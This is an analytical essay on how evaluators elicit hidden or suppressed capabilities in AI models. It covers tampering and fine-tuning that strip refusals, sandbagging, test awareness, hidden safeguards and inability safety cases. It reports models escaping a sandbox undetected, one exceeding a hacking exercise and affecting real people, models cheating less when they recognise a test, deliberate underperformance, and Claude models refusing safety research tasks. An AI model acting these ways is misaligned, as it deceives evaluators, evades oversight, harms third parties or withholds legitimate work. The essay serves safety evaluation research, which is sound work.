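Whether developers should steer or fine-tune a model in dangerous-capability evaluations depends on whom they are worried about. Someone who has the weights, whether published or stolen, can use every intervention described so far, so a test without fine-tuning will miss much of what this person could do. An ordinary user can only write prompts. A fine-tuned model is at best a stand-in for what that user could elicit, because an edit can put a model into states that no prompt produces.

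### Why testing with prompts gives a lower bound

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that testers should modify models even when users will only be able to prompt them. The worst behavior testers find with prompts is a lower bound on the worst behavior the model can produce, because someone else may later find a prompt that elicits something worse. More testing can raise this bound, but nobody can search all possible prompts, since there are far more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe.

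Che and colleagues propose testing language models under attacks stronger than any a user could carry out, much as structural engineers design buildings to carry several times the expected load. They call these attacks tampering, which they define as any change to a model's weights or internal states.

To test this, the researchers needed models with a known ability that someone had tried to remove. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These are forms of training meant to erase particular knowledge, in this case biology that could help someone make a weapon. The researchers saved eight versions from each method and added one model that another team had released, for a total of 65. Then they attacked every model in eleven ways. Five attacks added text to the prompt. The other six perturbed the model's internal states, deleted its least important weights, or fine-tuned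 it on unrelated text or on biology papers.

Each attack had to be the same for every test question, because an attack fitted to a single question could produce the right answer even if the model did not know it. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology for the original model and for the best version from five of the methods.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
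|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Someone who tested the rerouted model only with prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best prompt attack closed about 5% of the gap between that model and the original, while the best tampering attack closed about 91%. The only method that withstood tampering damaged the model so badly that it could hardly hold a conversation.

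The fine-tuning seems to have brought out knowledge the models already had rather than taught it to them. One version of the attack updated the weights only once, using 64 passages from non-hazardous biology papers, and still raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. A single update on harmless text can't have taught a model much about weapons. Che and colleagues report that all their fine-tuning took at most 16 updates, though their list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50, which are still very short.

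Tampering also took little compute. The fine-tuning attacks needed at most a few dozen passes through the model, while some of the automated prompt searches needed thousands.

### A cautious estimate, but not an upper bound

Che and colleagues then asked whether testers can use tampering to estimate how vulnerable a model is to prompt attacks they have not thought of. They treated their five prompt attacks as unseen and compared their success with that of tampering across the 65 models. The milder kinds of tampering (perturbing internal states, deleting weights and fine-tuning on unrelated text) tended to succeed on the same models as the prompt attacks. The researchers also used the results of four other attacks to predict the success of the worst prompt attack. The correlation between prediction and outcome rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the four included tampering.

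That gain is modest. The prompt attacks already correlated strongly with one another (0.78 to 0.97), so a tester can learn a good deal about the rest by trying a few.

Fine-tuning on biology papers was less useful for predicting which models were vulnerable, but the better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. As a harder test, team members from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used a private attack that the rest of the team could not access. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

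Fine-tuning therefore gave a cautious estimate of what prompts could do, but not a strict upper bound, since there were five exceptions. The original model in the table is another exception, since the best prompt attack raised its accuracy to 75% and the best tampering attack only to 71%. The password-locked Mistral models of Niyigaba and colleagues are a more serious exception, because a few worked examples in the prompt did much better on them than full fine-tuning.

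A strict upper bound on what prompts can elicit is hard to get. In principle, some change to the weights could make a model behave as if almost any given prompt were present, so the best possible fine-tuning should do at least as well as the best possible prompt. But the best possible fine-tuning includes training the model on the answers, which would give every model a score near 100%, so this bound is valid but useless. Testers instead run a few kinds of fine-tuning on limited data, which gives another lower bound, on what fine-tuning could achieve. It is usually higher than what prompts achieve, but this isn't guaranteed.

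The figure of 60 out of 65 also has limitations as evidence. All the models came from one base model, and versions saved from the same training run resemble each other, so they provide much less evidence than 65 unrelated models would. The predictions also carried over poorly to other tests. On a separate set of biology questions from UK AISI, success at tampering did little to predict a model's score after the researchers controlled for its score on the first set. Finally, the same experiment on nine models trained to refuse harmful requests gave similar results for fine-tuning, but nine models were too few to establish a correlation with the prompt attacks.

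### Removing refusals from 21 open models

Evaluations of models with published weights need to measure how well safeguards survive tampering. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 such models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine attacks, most of which fine-tuned the model on harmful or harmless examples. For each pair of model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of training settings and kept the most damaging one. They measured damage with StrongREJECT, which here scores each reply to a harmful request from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing it is.

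At least one attack raised the average score above 0.74 for every model, including five that other researchers had trained to withstand attacks. Preliminary tests on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, gave scores of 0.88 and 0.93, so larger models did not seem more resistant.

Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. When they maximized harmfulness alone, one Qwen model's general accuracy fell from 59% to 18%. Without the accuracy rule, that model would have looked very dangerous on StrongREJECT, even though it probably could not have helped anyone do much.

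The effort put into an attack also makes a large difference. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found that papers proposing defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside teams have broken the best defenses within several hundred. A developer that tests its own safeguards with one default attack is likely to overrate them.

The benchmark shows that anyone with these models' weights can remove their refusals, but not that the models are dangerous. A specific and convincing reply can still be wrong, and small models know little that would help a weapons maker. Measuring the danger requires testing what the models can do after their refusals are removed.

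### Training a model to be as dangerous as possible

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes such a test, which OpenAI ran before publishing the weights of gpt-oss. The researchers tried to make the model as capable as they could in biology and hacking, assuming an attacker would do the same, and called this malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, with access to a web browser. For hacking, they trained it to solve security challenges in a coding environment.

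The fine-tuned model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below its "High" risk threshold in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss may have slightly increased the biological capabilities available, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. Wallace and colleagues write that these results contributed to the decision to release the model.

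Whether the training brought out an existing ability or taught a new one makes little difference here, because an attacker who can teach the model a missing ability is as dangerous as one who finds it already there. Only the resources an attack requires matter, and OpenAI deliberately assumed an attacker with considerable skill and computing power.

The study is probably the best published example of worst-case testing, but its comparison with o3 is reassuring only if OpenAI judged o3 correctly. Its conclusion also depends on the quality of the training, since a better method might have elicited more capability from the same weights. A developer cannot recall published weights, so the estimate has to hold against methods that people invent years later. An evaluation of a closed model needs a smaller margin, because the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model if someone finds a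 better attack.

### What developers remove before they test

In their safety frameworks, the large developers accept that refusals can hide abilities. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to testing models that almost never refuse, which may require training a separate "helpful-only" variant, and to fine-tuning them when it plans to publish the weights. Under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, testers were to assume that attackers might bypass the safeguards or steal the weights, and so to test models without harmlessness training and consider what fine-tuning would add. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework places more emphasis on tools and other additions that people would build around a model.

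In practice, "without safeguards" can mean several things. Anthropic's recent models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share the same weights. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but only vetted people and organizations can use Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic based its risk assessment on Mythos 5.1 and judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

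For hacking tests, developers normally switch off the filters that accompany a released model, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains. But this doesn't change the model's own training, so the model may still refuse. In one UK AISI experiment, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off was asked to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can do. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), the model refused in 64% of runs. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts it did make succeeded without setting off an alarm. If it refused equally often in that sandbox, it escaped undetected in only about 16% of runs there.

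Both percentages are correct. The 16% measures what this version of the model does when asked, while the 45% is closer to what it can do, and so to what an attacker would get after removing its refusals. In other tests, too, refusals make it hard to tell what a model can do. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found that two Claude models often refused to work on safety research tasks.

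Removing safeguards also makes the test riskier. UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with the model's safeguards disabled and internet access enabled. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Testers who fine-tune a model to be as capable as possible would need even stricter isolation.

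Steering has had a smaller role in these assessments than fine-tuning or switching off filters. Anthropic used it to check Claude Opus 4.6's biology scores, but in the published examples, a steered score has not been the deciding factor in a release.

Outside testers usually have less access to a model and less information about it than the developer does. The nonprofit METR tests whether models could automate AI research. For Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) had black-box access through Anthropic's API and a small amount of information from the company. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model did so well that METR wrote that it would need harder tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

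The arrangement for Claude Mythos 5.2 was much the same, and METR (2026) notes that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR later published a broader assessment of Anthropic's research, based on much more internal information. This was an improvement, but knowing more about how a company uses its models does not let an evaluator fine-tune them. With only input and output access, METR could not have run the kind of training that exposed Cedar in the blind audit.

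### Models that suspect a test

Even a tester with good access must deal with models that recognize evaluations. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

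Other measurements give much lower numbers, mainly because they count different things:

| Model | What the testers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Runs in which it considered whether this was a test | 96% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Audits in which awareness of a test seemed to shape a choice | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Tests it correctly identified as tests | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Interactions in which it disclosed that awareness | 2.3% |

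The 43% comes from Anthropic, which had another model judge readings of Mythos 5.2's internal states. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that the rate was between 32% and 36% for three earlier models and criticizes Anthropic for not reporting how the awareness changed the model's behavior. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from UK AISI's tests, reported in *Evaluation Awareness* by the research institute IAPS. Opus 4.6's predecessor identified fewer tests (72%) but disclosed its awareness more often (11%), so a tester who relied on what the models wrote would have thought the problem was shrinking. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

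A model's suspicion that it is being tested only undermines the test if it changes the model's behavior, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. The tests measured how the models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the tests than in real use, the opposite of what one might expect if they suspected a test. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved the results in opposite directions.

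Claude Fable 5.2 seems to have reacted more strongly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave it a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated 34% of the time. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The previous version's rate barely changed (57% to 53%). This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. They may also agree with OpenAI's finding better than they first appear to, since the added sentence disclosed what the benchmark measured as well as its existence.

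These experiments concern how models choose to behave, whereas the worry in a dangerous-capability evaluation is that a model would recognize the test and deliberately fail. Mistral Large did this on arithmetic questions, but it wrote that it was failing on purpose. Testers may not be able to count on such admissions for much longer. According to 凤凰网, UK AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. Earlier models could only do this with problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

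Anthropic's safety argument depends partly on its models being unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which is one of the main claims in its *Risk Report* (2026). The report lists as limitations that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes, and that models might more often be aware that they are being tested.

### When a safeguard looks like a lack of ability

A model can also score below its ability because its developer has deliberately limited it. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard against its use in developing advanced AI. According to the model's system card, the safeguard would limit the model's effectiveness on such requests without telling the user, for example by changing the prompt, adding steering vectors or making small changes to the weights. Anthropic thus proposed using steering to suppress an ability, whereas most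 of this research considers using it to elicit one. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, describes the result as a silent downgrade to a less capable model.

AI researchers objected strongly, and Anthropic changed the policy within days. Flagged requests now visibly go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and developers using the programming interface receive a reason for each refusal. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the company explained why it had hidden the safeguard. It said that a hidden safeguard can be narrower, with few false alarms, and be ready sooner, because people can probe a visible one for weaknesses and making it robust takes time. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized.

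Hidden safeguards are especially damaging to outside evaluations, though the argument for secrecy has some merit. Suppose a researcher gives a model 100 AI development tasks, of which it can do 60%. A hidden safeguard reroutes half of them to a weaker model that can do only 20%. The researcher will count 30 + 10 = 40 successes and report a 40% success rate, with no sign that anything is wrong. If the safeguard is visible, the researcher can exclude the 50 rerouted tasks and find a 60% success rate on the rest, as long as the rerouted tasks were not unusually hard or easy.

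More prompting would not necessarily reveal the error. Checking for the usual signs of sandbagging would not necessarily reveal it either, because the model that answered was performing as well as it could. Only the developer, or a tester with access to the model behind the safeguard, could detect the error.

The right estimate depends on the threat. 40% is a fair estimate of what an ordinary user could get from the service, at least until someone finds a way around the safeguard. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the safeguard and get 60%, or more after fine-tuning.

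## What a failed elicitation says about absence

When an evaluation finds no sign of an ability, the developer usually wants to conclude that the model lacks it, not just that the testers failed to elicit it. Weak methods, sandbagging and hidden safeguards can make that conclusion wrong. How likely it is to be wrong depends partly on what we mean by having an ability.

### Succeeding if it tried

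*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) adapts a philosophical account of human abilities to models. Roughly, a model can do a task if it would reliably succeed when it tried. More exactly, there must be some background conditions, such as a prompt and a sampling method, under which the model reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at the task.

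The word "reliably" excludes success by luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every token at random. It could in principle write any text, but it is capable of very little. The level of reliability required is partly a matter of choice. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds, one below which success is practically impossible and a higher one above which the model counts as capable. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts might fall between them, and it would then be misleading to say either that it has the ability or that it lacks it.

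Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioral test for "trying" that does not require the model to have intentions. The output should change when the task changes, but not when only the wording does. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is right, but it would also be 57 for 24 + 34, so the model is not trying to add. An evaluator should discard such outputs and count successes among the rest.

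Sandbagging can defeat this test. A model that deliberately adds one to every sum would answer 58 to 23 + 34 and 59 to 24 + 34, however the questions were worded. It would pass the test for trying to add but get every answer wrong, so it would seem unable to add. The full account gives the right verdict, because "giving the sum plus one" explains the answers better than "adding badly" does, but the evaluator has to think of that explanation first. A model that imitates a weaker one would be harder to catch, because its deliberate mistakes would look like real failures. Harding and Sharadin accept that behavior may not be enough to determine what a model is trying to do, and that researchers may have to examine its internals.

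### Abilities that appear only after an intervention

On this account, training a model to refuse harmful requests reduces how often it attempts them, but usually not its ability to carry them out. In those cases, a steering vector that removes refusals reveals an ability the model already had.

When a vector raises the success rate among genuine attempts, as the vectors trained on correct answers seem to have done, it is less clear whether the original model had the ability. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its weights and architecture and treat everything else as background conditions. Steering doesn't change the weights, so it could count as a background condition, in which case the original model had the ability. But adding the same vector at every token is equivalent to changing a bias, a set of numbers that a layer always adds to its output, and biases normally count as weights.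 On that reading, the steered model is a new model, and its success is only indirect evidence about the original.

Harding and Sharadin regard success after fine-tuning as evidence that the original model had the ability if the fine-tuning took very little computing power compared with the original training.

Whether an ability that appears only after training counts as already present depends on whether the training examples could have taught it. Ten examples cannot teach a model to write working programs in many styles, but a million could, so success after a million would mostly show that the model can learn. For a thousand examples, the answer depends on the ability. They are probably too few to teach a model general reasoning from scratch, but they can easily teach it a thousand facts.

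An evaluator can avoid much of this problem by reporting how performance changes with the amount of training. "It fails after ten examples and succeeds after a thousand" is more useful than "present" or "absent", since it indicates who could obtain the ability. Harding and Sharadin similarly suggest measuring how hard an ability is to elicit by the computing power that fine-tuning requires.

### What an absence claim has to specify

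The claim that a model cannot do something is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a method, a budget and an actor. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) lists details that a report should give about the system, including its version, form of access, settings, tools and any limit on tokens or queries. The actor matters because people differ in the effort and skill they can apply. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) argues that limited elicitation may be enough to assess what an unsophisticated attacker could do. For more capable attackers, testers should improve their prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further work helps little.

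A usable claim might be that a professional hacker with the weights, 200 attempts per task and 1,000 training examples could not get this version of the model to complete a given attack. This is much narrower than "the model cannot hack", but other people can check it and tell when it no longer applies, for instance when someone collects 10,000 examples.

Anyone who claims that an ability is absent also has to specify whether they mean the model or the service built around it. Harding and Sharadin consider a content filter that blocks every harmful output. The filtered service can't produce harmful outputs, but the model inside it still can.

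### The arithmetic of finding nothing

A model that fails n times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 3/n. The exact 95% bound is the success rate p at which n straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A model with a success rate above about 1% would succeed at least once in more than 95% of tests with 300 attempts each.

Whether a 1% success rate counts as absence depends on the actor. Someone who can make 1,000 attempts and recognize a success would almost certainly get one, but someone who has a single attempt and is caught if it fails would usually get none.

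Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows why the number of attempts matters. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of 13 new hacking challenges from start to finish. Google attempts each challenge 10 to 200 times, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counts it as solved if any attempt works. At 95% confidence, ten failures on a challenge are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, and 200 failures with a rate of up to 1.5%.

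This bound accounts only for bad luck in sampling. If all 300 attempts use the same poor prompt, we learn little about what a better one would elicit, and a model that fails on purpose can keep failing however many attempts we make. We also need to know how likely the method was to find the ability if the model had it.

Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that a model has an ability. In 100 such cases, the model will have it in about 30. A method that detects the ability 90% of the time, with no false alarms, will find it in 27 of those cases and miss it in 3. It will also find nothing in the 70 cases where the ability is absent, so the model has the ability in 3 of the 73 cases where the method finds nothing, or about 4%. A method that detects the ability only 30% of the time, again with no false alarms, will miss it in 21 cases. The model then has the ability in 21 of the 91 cases where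 the method finds nothing, or about 23%, which is not much below the 30% we started with.

In general, if π is the prior probability that the ability exists and d is the detection rate, the probability after a failed test is

π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)]

Using several weak methods helps only if they fail for different reasons. Five independent methods that each detect 30% of abilities would together miss 17%, so if all five find nothing, the probability that the model has the ability falls to about 7%. If all five miss the same abilities, the probability stays at 23%. A whole family of fixed edits failed on the rerouted models, which suggests that shared failures are a real concern.

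### Why planted abilities may be easier to find

The detection rate strongly affects the answer, but researchers can measure it only on abilities they have planted, as in password-locked models. Some methods recover nearly all of the hidden performance in those models, but there are several reasons not to use that figure in the formula.

The locks may be superficial. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities rather than altering them. Abilities that the original training left half-formed or disconnected, or that no prompt reaches, could be much harder to elicit.

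Selection also makes the rates look better, because researchers adjust a method until it works on the models they have, checking their progress against the known answer. An evaluator facing a new model has no such feedback and may stop too early.

Natural abilities could also be easier to find, because many of them may fail to appear only for lack of a good prompt, whereas a locked model has learned to suppress its ability. A rate measured on locked models might therefore be too pessimistic for abilities that nobody has prompted well, but too optimistic for a model that hides an ability in ways the researchers did not anticipate.

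Nobody can measure the natural rate directly, because an ability that no method ever finds is never counted. A partial solution would be to check whether the methods available when older models were released would have found the abilities that people discovered later. Until then, an evaluator should average over a range of plausible rates. Someone who thinks 90% and 30% are equally likely should use 60%, which leaves a 15% chance that the ability exists in the example above.

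### An inability case, premise by premise

Developers use safety cases to turn claims that a model lacks a capability into decisions. In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step why the risks of using a system in a particular way are acceptable, and gives evidence for each step. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes an inability argument as an argument that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. This notion of inability is close to Harding and Sharadin's definition of lacking a capability.

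Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for such an argument about hacking. It starts from the claim that the risk is acceptable and breaks this down into attack scenarios, then tasks that stand in for them, then test results. The template also lists "defeaters", or reasons a step might fail. For example, a government might fine-tune the model on a private collection of software vulnerabilities that the testers do not have.

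Google DeepMind has made a similar argument about misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The argument concerns situational awareness, the ability to discover and use facts about one's own deployment, and stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight. In one stealth challenge, a model working in customer support can handle more requests by breaking rules, but an automatic check sometimes catches and penalizes violations. In one situational awareness challenge, the model's settings limit it to very short outputs, and it can complete its task only by noticing the limit and changing the settings.

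Google reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. Concluding from these scores that the model is safe requires at least six premises.

| Premise | What would undermine it |
|---|---|
| Severe harm requires basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of top humans | A route to harm that needs less of either |
| A model with both abilities would pass the challenges | Abilities that appear only in other settings |
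| The model failed most of the challenges | Successes too rare to show up in the sample |
| The testers did enough to bring out its best performance | A better prompt, tool or training method |
| The model was not holding back | Sandbagging |
| The result applies to the deployed model | Later training or new tools that complete an ability |

Rare successes are a modest threat here. Google made 50 attempts, and a model that fails 50 times could still succeed up to 5.8% of the time. But a saboteur caught in 19 of 20 attempts would soon be stopped, provided someone acts when it is caught. Consistency seems to have mattered for the next model too. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* says that Google reported some impressive results on its misalignment tests but judged the model too inconsistent to reach the threshold.

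Weak elicitation has a different meaning here because the harm would come from the model itself rather than from an outside attacker, and a model cannot normally add a steering vector to its own activations. Passing a stealth challenge only under steering would therefore not show that the model could evade oversight in deployment, but it would be a reason to worry that the next round of training might make the same change permanent.

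Sandbagging is the most serious threat to this argument. Goemans and colleagues considered it less relevant to cases that deal only with human misuse, but the argument here is meant to rule out danger from a model that might deceive its developers. A model needs some situational awareness and stealth to fake failure convincingly on a test of those abilities, so a low score could come from a model with very little of them or a lot. Goemans and colleagues recommend fine-tuning as a check and suggest looking for breaks in the trend across related models. Google found that an early version of Gemini 3 Pro did much worse than Gemini 2.5 models on one stealth challenge, although it scored about the same on the others. This probably has an ordinary explanation, but evaluators should use fine-tuning to check results like it.

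Google used the inability argument for Gemini 3 Pro. Outside testers found that the model had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances, and Google replied that severe harm was very unlikely because the model lacked enough stealth and situational awareness. At the time, Google called this approach exploratory and did not tie it to explicit criteria for accepting risk. It has since formalized the approach in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Google will deem the risk acceptable if a model reaches none of the framework's capability levels, including one for stealth and situational awareness, because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" for significant harm.

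Uncertainty also adds up across premises. If each of the six were independently 95% likely to be true, the chance that all six were true would be 74%. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template treats claims as either true or false, and suggest attaching probabilities to them.

Their template also assumes that the only important reasons for underestimating an ability are too little effort by testers and sandbagging by the model. That seems too narrow. The small models that computed a correct sum but did not use it to check an answer were not sandbagging, and no amount of sampling would have connected the sum to the check.

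### Removing the knowledge before training

All of this evidence comes from testing a finished model. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that safety cases for advanced AI rely too heavily on such tests. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in testing. They suggest, for example, that developers change a model's training to limit its knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

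To test a version of this, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first removed documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed about 8% to 9% of the documents. For comparison, they applied circuit-breaking to a model trained on the unfiltered text. This is the same kind of rerouting that made fixed edits fail in the password-locked models.

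Both approaches lowered scores on questions about hazardous biology by broadly similar amounts, with little effect on general knowledge. Testing only the finished models could not have shown which of them still held the knowledge.

When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on encyclopedia text unrelated to biology, the circuit-broken models quickly regained their hazardous knowledge, but the filtered models did not improve. The text could not have taught the missing facts, so the recovery indicates that the knowledge was still in the circuit-broken models' weights.

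The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on papers about the hazardous topics. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens, which took roughly 17 hours on two high-end chips, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps.

| Retraining | After circuit-breaking | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | Knowledge returns quickly | No improvement |
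| Text on the hazardous topics | Much less resistant than filtering | Substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps |

Those 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the original training data, so this was a small amount of fine-tuning by Harding and Sharadin's measure. But if it had restored the knowledge, we could not have inferred that the filtered model already had it, because the papers contained the relevant facts. The content of the training examples can therefore matter more than the amount of computing power used to train on them.

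Ten thousand steps is not a very high practical barrier. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training data may be the real obstacle, since the dataset they used and its tests reportedly cost over $200,000 to make.

### What filtered models reveal about elicitation

Filtered models are also useful as controls because they can show how often a method seems to find an ability the model lacks. Password-locked models already provide the method's false negative rate.

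O'Brien and colleagues optimized edits to the models' internal states to make the models answer 32 practice questions correctly. The edits were surprisingly effective at raising the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions, but not when the researchers scored each answer separately, so that the model could not compare the options. The researchers suspect that the edits made the models better at guessing. Guessing can score well above chance, since always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, where chance is 25%. Training on deliberately false biology often raised the filtered models' scores too, although false statements should not teach correct facts. An evaluator who saw either improvement in an ordinary model could easily mistake it for hidden knowledge.

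Filtering a model's training data is only limited evidence that the model lacks the filtered knowledge. The filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a claim that they lack a capability should apply only when they have no search tools and no further fine-tuning. Circuit-breaking stopped the models from using supplied passages, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. The models were also small by current standards, and a more capable model might infer some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data.

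Developers still have to test whether a filter worked, but filtering gives them a reason to expect that an ability is absent before any test. Suppose filtering lowers the prior probability of an ability from 30% to 5%, and a weak method detects the ability only 30% of the time when it is present. If that method finds nothing, the probability falls to about 4%, the same as after the strong method found nothing without filtering.

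This works best for knowledge that comes from a small, recognizable set of documents. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering out toxic text did not reliably prevent toxic behavior in other teams' models, and suggest that such tendencies don't depend on precise facts. Stealth seems even harder to filter out, because it draws on planning and on understanding what other people can see, which a model could learn from almost any novel or news report. For abilities like that, a claim that a model lacks them still has to rest mainly on failed attempts to elicit them.
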